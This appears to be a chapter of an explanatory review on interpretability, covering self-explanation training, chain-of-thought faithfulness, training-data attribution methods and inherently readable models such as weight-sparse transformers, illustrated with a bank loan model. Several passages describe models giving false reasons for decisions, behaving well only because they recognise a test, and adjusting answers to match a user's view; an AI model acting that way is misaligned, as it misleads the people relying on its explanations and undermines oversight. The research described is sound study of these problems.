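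A sensible explanation might help readers only because it describes what any model would consider. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families. A model's own explanation seems to contain something extra, but another model's explanation of the same answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

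*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Explanations that help people predict a model may still not help them judge how much to trust it, since readers may also rely on explanations too much.

### Training a model to explain its own computation

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned separate models for three kinds of question, using explanations already verified by other means.

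One question was what an internal feature responds to. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, the answer would be "city names". The correct answers were existing labels for sparse autoencoder features, taken from Neuronpedia, an online reference.

Another question was what effect replacing part of the model's internal activity would have. The researchers ran the model on text such as "Paris is the capital of", swapped in activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.

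The last question was what would happen without part of the input. The researchers added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answers with and without the hint.

The training used the usual fine-tuning loss, but the data was different because the correct explanation depends on how a particular model works.

The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right for the two experiments that changed something. An explanation counted as exactly right only if it was correct about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

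| Model giving the explanation | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made Qwen better at predicting whether removing the hint would change its answer. Without training, it predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, but its answer changed for about half of them.

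Qwen also explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. For feature descriptions, though, closely related models did equally well. Descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the correct labels when the model wrote them itself, 77 when the older Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 70 when Qwen did. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal activity rather than from being the same model.

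Qwen may have had an advantage on the hint questions simply because it could work out its own answer without the hint, while Llama had to predict Qwen's answer. That is useful self-knowledge, but it doesn't require insight into how the hint affected the computation. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must check such explanations against more rigorous methods.

### Keeping the explanation up to date

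Training a model to explain itself changes its weights, and so may change the behaviour it is learning to explain. The explanations could end up describing the old model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with hints in multiple-choice questions, moral judgements of people's stories, and refusals of requests. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

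The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from the old model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The model's behaviour still drifted a little. Where the original and trained models should have had different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the trained model in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases for the three tasks. This is surprising because all the training explanations described the original model. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

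A likely reason is that the model learns to reuse the computation behind an answer when it explains that answer. On the hint questions, Guo and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity at many positions and measured the effects on both the answers and explanations. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

They then combined explanation training with other training that changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model learned to answer nonsense questions for which it had seen no explanations. For 90.5% of these questions, it still correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer. In another, training on warm, empathetic conversations changed the model's behaviour on the hint questions, and its explanations changed with it.

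This is promising for a bank that retrains its model regularly, since it might not have to collect new explanations each time. But the old explanations must still mostly match the model's behaviour. In an experiment that deliberately included wrong explanations in the training data, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60%. Each model also learned only one narrow type of explanation, about a cue that the researchers had already identified.

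### Training the written reasoning itself

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts how the first would answer an altered question, such as the same question without a hint. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction becomes a positive training example. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for instance to disclose the hint's influence, and the software tries again up to ten times.

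On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of hint-influenced answers that the reader model detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training makes the influence visible but doesn't necessarily remove it. In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's doughnut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion. Afterward, the model wrote that it would normally answer "yes" but would adjust its response to match the user's view.

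Training a model to reason faithfully worked much better than prompting it to. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points on a combined measure of detection and false alarms.

The improvement was also narrow. Hase and Potts report gains of about 35 points for planted hints but about 2 points for more general variations on a question, and training on one didn't improve the other. A credit file contains evidence both for and against an answer, but training helped little with hints that counted against one. The combined measure rose from 53% to 57% for those hints and from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer.

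### Questions without a known answer

All these methods get their correct explanations from experiments or existing labels. For many of the questions they cover, a bank could skip the explanation and run the experiment. Trained explanations would be most valuable for questions that no clean experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

Nobody can measure accuracy directly on such questions, but researchers can test how well training generalises to unfamiliar ones. *Would this change your answer?* used an AI investigator to find odd behaviour in thousands of ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to search for the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error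 in 1 of 30.

The researchers then trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new conversations, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which the training hadn't included. These gains transferred much more widely than those Hase and Potts found.

However, the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts without that training. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, perhaps because working out its own answer to a quiz question does not help a model judge whether a parameter's name matters.

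Predicting the effect of a named edit is also easier than finding the cause of an answer. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, only the larger model improved at attributing its answers to planted hints. On new behaviours, the explanations helped weak readers predict what the models would do but misled strong readers, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The refused applicant needs this kind of open-ended explanation because they don't know which fact to ask about.

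### Tandem training

Readers may also be unable to follow a model's reasoning. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, give the example of a proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A model might begin by defining a generating function, which is valid but would confuse many readers, even though a simple proof by induction would do.

One method pairs a strong model with a weaker one. The two write a solution together, and after each word a coin toss decides which model continues. If the final answer is correct, the strong model is trained to make that text more likely, while the weaker model stays unchanged. The strong model learns to write in a way the weaker one can continue, because otherwise the pair won't reach a correct answer.

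West and colleagues tested this on school maths problems with two versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The stronger version used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. After 20 rounds of tandem training, it had stopped using the notation. Reinforcement learning without the weaker partner left the figure at 99%, so the partner caused the change. When the partner wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger version switched to that language within 80 rounds.

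Accuracy fell from 39% to 33% in the first 20 rounds, though it stayed above the weaker model's 24%. The simple form of reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of the drop, because accuracy also fell when the strong model trained alone. Learning from failed solutions and giving less weight to the partner's words made the drop smaller.

Tandem training makes reasoning easier to follow, which may help people find mistakes in it. It doesn't make the reasoning faithful, and West and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a loan model decides to refuse an applicant because of their postcode but writes that their debts are too high. A weaker model could easily continue from that written reason to "refuse", and training would reward the pair if that was the correct answer. The method does push the strong model somewhat towards writing what its partner needs to finish the task.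 But the strong model works alone after training, and nothing then forces its answer to depend on the steps it writes.

### Rewarding explanations for how they look

A bank might instead pay staff to rate its model's explanations and fine-tune the model on the ratings. The raters would see the application, the decision and the explanation, but not the computation. They would give "debts are high relative to income" the same score whether the debts or the postcode had caused the refusal.

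In general, if the reward depends only on the input x, the output y and the explanation e, the highest-scoring explanation is

$$e^{*}(x,y) = \arg\max_{e} R(x,y,e)$$

This formula doesn't include the cause of the decision, so two models that refuse the same applicant for different reasons would get the highest reward for the same explanation, even if it is false for one of them. Training could make that model's explanations less accurate, because accurately mentioning the postcode would probably get a lower rating. Fine-tuning can teach a model to give false reasons for its decisions, as it did with the Pando models.

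The bank can reduce this problem by making the reward depend on the model's measured behaviour, as Hase and Potts did. For example, it could reward the explanation about debts only if lowering the debts on the application raises the probability of approval by a meaningful amount. The model would then get no reward for naming a fact that didn't matter, though it could still leave out one that did.

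## Can retraining show which training data caused an output?

A developer can show which training data caused an output by retraining the model without certain examples and checking whether the output changes. To find out whether its model learned to refuse people in new jobs from the recession-year decisions, the bank can retrain it without those decisions and run the refused applicant's form through the new model. The bank can delete the new model after this comparison. The method works well for large groups of examples. Because it rarely works for a single document and costs too much for the largest models, most researchers try to predict the result without retraining.

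### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest version removes one example. Let D be the training data, z one example, θ(D) the weights that training on D produces, and f some measurement of the model, such as the applicant's margin towards approval. The leave-one-out effect of z is

$$\Delta_z = f\big(\theta(D \setminus z)\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

Retraining is the reference standard because it actually makes the change in question and assumes nothing about the model's design. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that even laypeople can understand it.

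Measuring the effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs. A bank with 4,000 past applications would have to fine-tune its model 4,001 times, which might be possible for a small model. This is impractical for pretraining, since few organisations can afford even one run. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that needs fewer runs. Feldman and Zhang trained models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the average result of the models trained with it to that of the models trained without it, so every run provided information about every example.

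### One document and two hundred

Training is partly random, so a retrained model would differ somewhat even if the bank removed nothing. Suppose the applicant's margin averages −2 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of approval is then typically between 8% and 18%, depending only on the random seed. Suppose also that 200 of the 4,000 applications date from the recession year, and that removing one of them raises the average margin by 0.005, while removing all 200 raises it by 1.5.

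If the bank trains R models with the data in question and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error is 0.22. The effect of the whole group is nearly seven times as large, so the bank could hardly miss it. The effect of one application is about a forty-fifth of the standard error. To make it twice the standard error, the bank would need 80,000 runs of each kind.

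Adding up single effects would also make the bank underestimate the group's effect, because 200 × 0.005 is only 1.0, not 1.5. The recession-year decisions affect the model in much the same way, so when one is missing the other 199 largely make up for it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that groups of similar examples often have a larger effect than the sum of their members' effects.

The average can hide other differences too. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine one training example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Both have the same average effect, but a developer who retrains once without the second example will probably see no change. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found examples whose removal barely changed the average output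 but made outputs vary much more between runs.

The bank could avoid the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the runs differ only in the missing application. But it would then be measuring the application's influence only for those weights and that order. When Panda and colleagues swapped two images in the training order of a small network, the estimated influence of one of them fell sharply.

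### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model, without retraining it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to modern machine learning. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the weights after training on all n examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after training without z, then

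$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

The last term is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how sensitive that loss is to each weight. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure its curvature. The inverse of H converts the gradient into a change in the weights. This change is larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving the weights in those directions has little effect on the average loss over the other examples. The gradient of f converts the change in the weights into a change in the measurement. The factor 1/n appears because the loss on z is multiplied by 1/n in the average.

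Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight θ, which is trained to match the debt ratios z of 100 applicants with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each. Training sets θ to their average, say 30%. For an applicant at 80%, the gradient of the loss is 30 − 80 = −50. The Hessian is 1, and if f is just θ, its gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that removing this applicant will change θ by −50/100 = −0.5 points, while the true change is −0.51.

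The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. Large networks don't meet them, because developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum and many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. In the earlier example where missed payments and renting always coincided, raising u and lowering v by the same amount left the loss unchanged. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, known as damping, but this changes the estimate. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights also has a billion billion entries, far too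 many to compute directly.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence function estimates so often disagree with retraining in neural networks. Most of the disagreement came from damping, from stopping training early, and from retraining the model from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the finished weights. Errors in the calculation itself mattered much less. They concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, roughly how the existing model would change if it unlearned one example while keeping its other predictions about the same. Those answers can help a developer find mislabelled examples, but they don't justify telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if it had trained its model without a certain record.

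### Learning the effects from many retrained models

Another approach is to retrain many times on random subsets and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where S is the set of examples used for training and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of example i. ContextCite fits a similar formula to the sentences in a prompt, but there each data point costs one run of the model, and here it costs a whole training run. For a standard set of small images, the formula predicted the outputs of models trained on new subsets almost perfectly. To measure the true output for each subset, the researchers averaged 100 models trained on it.

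*TRAK* (2023) made data attribution computationally practical for larger models, including language models such as BERT and mT5. It treats the network as approximately linear in its weights and uses compressed gradients from a few trained copies. Its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation holds.

The same year, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the training passages identified as influential tended to share fewer words with the output. But the researchers checked their estimates against answers to the substitute question that Bae and colleagues had identified, not against retraining, so their work can't show what the models would have done without those passages.

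### MAGIC

The most accurate method so far comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. They point out that the expected error of any prediction $\hat f$ about a retrained model has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the randomness of training, so it can't be attributed to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes the second part zero, and ask how this specific model would have turned out with different data.

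Each example gets an importance $w_i$, which is 1 if training includes it and 0 if not. MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each importance, then predicts

$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

An ordinary influence function tries to infer this response from the final weights alone.

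To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, and removed 1% of the examples, the correlation was 0.97. Older methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods 0.25. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the formula is a straight-line approximation. The bank would also want to remove related examples rather than random ones, and the combined effect of related examples is less likely to equal the sum of their individual effects.

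For each output it explains, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. That could be practical for a bank explaining one disputed decision by a small fine-tuned model, provided it could repeat the original training exactly. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard ones don't. One remedy is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but the analysis then ignores everything the model learned earlier. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs by tracing weighted mixtures of them back through training together. They tested this on a language model with only 92 million weights.

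Methods that scale further still agree only moderately with retraining. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. They had to use GPT-2 small and 1,024 passages of text to check their method against leave-one-out retraining. They trained 2,550 models for this check, covering 50 removals of a single passage and 50 random seeds. Their method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.40 with the effects measured by retraining, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method.

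The scores were more useful for choosing groups. Li and colleagues removed the 128 passages with the highest scores for a given test passage from a larger set of 232,585. This raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on that test passage by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring passages reduced it by 0.07 on average. These averages cover only ten test passages.

### Do high scores find the right examples?

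In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to create test cases with known answers. They trained one model on a body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that supported a fact, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. They kept the facts that only the first model had learned, then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

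Even with the best method, only 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%. The methods did better on some grammatical rules, reaching up to 86% on one. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But some, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", seemed to rank highly only because they were short and mentioned the right place.

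The retraining showed how hard it is to trace a fact to particular sentences. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models could often get the answer from other evidence. The models were small and each was trained with a single seed, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also found that redundant information makes attribution less accurate.

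In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed from the training data. Removing the indirect evidence that influence functions ranked highest damaged the models' grammar more than removing the same number of random sentences. The influence scores therefore identified sentences that mattered, though the researchers don't claim that the scores predict the size of the effect.

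### Matching text is not the same as a cause

Some tools search the training data for text that matches the output, without testing whether that text caused it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built at the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of training tokens. It uses a sorted index to find long word-for-word matches, then ranks the documents that contain them by how relevant their words are. It requires no gradients or retraining.

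A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it affected the output. If the bank's letter begins "We regret to inform you", the search may find thousands of documents with that phrase, and leaving any one of them out of training would not change the letter. A search can also miss text that did affect the output. In the subliminal learning experiments, a model picked up a favourite animal from lists of numbers, which a search for the animal's name would not have found. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in copied code broke up the matches, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer snippets.

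Li and colleagues measured the difference between similarity and influence. An AI judge gave examples found by a similarity search over the model's internal vectors a relevance score of 2.83 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those found by an older gradient method. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the examples from each method, those from the similarity search had about a quarter as much effect on the output as those from the gradient method.

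Word matching can still outperform influence functions when what the model learns depends on particular words. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test of "himself" and "herself", all of the top ten results from a standard keyword search were the right kind of sentence, compared with 30% for the best influence function.

### Remove and retrain

Researchers have also used retraining to test feature attributions, which concern parts of the input rather than the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The test deletes the pixels that the attribution method scores highest from every image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in favour of the method. Retraining ensures that images with missing pixels are not unusual for the model being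 tested.

But this has the same drawback as fine-tuning a model on texts with missing words, because it tests the retrained model rather than the one the attribution is about. Suppose the bank's model relies entirely on missed payments, and an attribution correctly gives them the highest score. If the bank deletes missed payments from every application and retrains, the new model can use renting instead, because the two coincide in the data. Accuracy then stays the same, so ROAR gives a correct attribution a poor rating. The ROAR paper acknowledges that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

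The new model can even learn from the deletions, because the positions of the missing pixels are a clue to the right answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attributions in ways that couldn't add any information about the model, and this often improved the attributions' ROAR scores. Blurry attributions tended to score better. ROAR therefore measures how well a new model performs without certain inputs, which may have little to do with what the old model used.

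### Who can use the answer?

Developers benefit most from tracing outputs to training data, because they have the data and can act on whole groups of examples. Li and colleagues found a fine-tuning example in which the model added a disclaimer and then wrote a discriminatory monologue anyway. It was ranked the most influential example for many sensitive requests on other subjects, and the similarity search had missed it. A developer could rewrite such examples, retrain, and check whether the behaviour improves. However, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

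A rights holder, such as a novelist, may want to know how much a book contributed to a model's output. A text search can show that the developer used the book. Retraining without it, known as leave-one-out retraining, would probably show almost no effect, since reviews, quotations and similar novels teach the model much of the same material. The same would be true for nearly every other novelist, even if removing all their books together made the model much worse, so paying authors by leave-one-out effect would give them almost nothing. Shapley values could divide the credit for the whole collection, but calculating them exactly would require retraining on every possible subset of the books. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on influence functions instead could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

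The refused applicant could learn that the recession-year decisions lowered their chance of approval from about 38% to 12%. That might support a complaint that the bank trained its model on unsuitable data. The applicant still wouldn't know which facts on their form led to the refusal, or what to change before applying again. If the bank always takes the model's more likely answer, it would usually have refused them even with a model trained without those decisions.

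## Can a model be trained so that its computation is readable?

Developers can train a language model so that part of its computation is readable. So far, people can trace circuits step by step only in very small models of this kind. In the largest one, they can read only the last step before the output.

The case for training readable models goes back to 2019, when the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions require inherently interpretable models rather than post hoc explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite her argument in *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of medical triage.

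On tables of meaningful facts, such as credit records, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, and Rudin used this to dispute the usual objection that readable models are less capable. The objection is stronger for free text. In the CamemBERT experiment, the readable logistic regression made more than twice as many errors as the language model, and no simple model can write a customer a letter. Some researchers have therefore trained the language model itself under constraints meant to make its computation readable.

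### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the vectors it reads, so the model can spread one concept over many neurons (superposition). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

The researchers trained small transformers on Python code with the usual next-token loss. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The limit on connections, rather than the loss, encouraged readability, because it discourages a model from using more neurons than necessary to represent a concept.

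The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda n$$

where n is the number of nodes in the circuit and λ sets the penalty for each one. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes one number. The algorithm froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

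The circuits could do their tasks with the rest of the model frozen, and the model did a task badly when the researchers ablated only the circuit for it. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those the same method found in a "dense" model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well.

### How the model closes a string

A piece of text in Python can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely.

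In the first layer, one neuron is positive whenever a token opens a string, whichever mark it uses. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the other's as its value. At the end of the string the query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to wherever the key is high, which is the opening mark. The head's output is then

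$$\sum_t a_t v_t \approx v_{\text{opening mark}}$$

where $a_t$ is the share of attention on token t and $v_t$ is that token's value. A positive result makes the model write a double mark, and a negative result a single one.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning in all the training code, while others also respond to unrelated things.

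### A mistake the circuit predicted

Another task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The researchers found that the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 distinguishes them. But two opening brackets among 50 tokens average only 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the model should write one closing bracket instead of two.

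Gao and colleagues tested the model on long nested lists and found this mistake. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment above it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence for an account of a circuit than a plausible label is, because a wrong account would probably have predicted something else. A bank would also want such predictions, because they identify inputs on which the model can't be trusted before any customer submits one.

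However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. The circuits also don't fully pass a stricter test of faithfulness, in which researchers swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing and check whether the output stays the same.

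### How many single weights can people describe?

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may have other roles elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked how many weights have one short description that holds across all the text a model processes. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered around words like "called" and "shouted".

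To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and computed

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, if activating the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

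Rules held up reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% of those from a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for a dense version of the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model. Sparse training made weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases.

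### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If an ordinary loan model cost a bank £10,000 a year to run, a sparse one that worked as well would cost between £1 million and £10 million.

Better software could reduce this inefficiency but probably not remove it, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use much slower circuits.

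The researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect models of this kind ever to match frontier models. However, a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to read.

### Labelling a trillion tokens with concepts

Guide Labs chose a much less demanding constraint for Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Madsen and colleagues presented in August 2026. Most of the network is an ordinary dense transformer, but just before the output, a layer called a concept bottleneck makes the prediction pass through concepts with human-readable names.

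A loan model with a simple concept bottleneck might first score an applicant 0.9 for "high debt" and 0.2 for "stable job", then base its decision on a weighted sum of these scores. Training it requires examples labelled with concepts as well as decisions. Nobody had such labels for the text that language models learn from, so Guide Labs made them.

The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model gave each passage tags for its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts. Another model learned to assign these concepts to new passages, then labelled the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

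Some of this model's labels fit the text only loosely. An AI judge rated the relevance of its labels for new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Nine human annotators also looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the concepts' names. They considered the words a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then compared possible names without knowing who had written them, and gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The automatic names therefore seem as good as human ones, though some of the concepts are unclear.

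### How Steerling splits a prediction

Let h be the vector that the transformer produces for a token. The concept layer rewrites it as

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the named concepts, each with a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder ε is whatever the two sums don't cover.

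The output layer only multiplies this vector by a fixed set of weights $W_y$ for each possible token y, so the token's logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose a loan model of this kind gives "refuse" a logit of 4.0. Of that, 1.5 might come from "personal debt", 0.7 from other named concepts, 1.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. In the final version of Steerling, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute for each token, so a person could look through the whole list.

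The split is exact, but only because ε is defined as whatever is left over. It would be equally exact with concept directions chosen at random, in which case the remainder would be large and the names meaningless. Guide Labs therefore added three terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, the software first computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once in it:

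$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens give 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The independence loss penalizes overlap between the unnamed concepts and the named ones. Training also randomly drops the remainder so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

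Unlike most language models, Steerling starts each block of 64 tokens as blanks and fills in the one it is most confident about first. This also helps with explanations. Because the model was trained on text with blanks, an engineer can blank out an input word without creating the kind of strange text that makes deletion tests hard to interpret.

### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's logits, averaged over its predictions. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the loan example it would be 90%, even though named concepts supply only 55% of the logit. An applicant can't do much with the information that an unnamed concept counted against them.

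Guide Labs could have removed the remainder, which would raise the figure to 100% by definition. In a small experiment, removing it made the model noticeably less capable, so the company kept the remainder.

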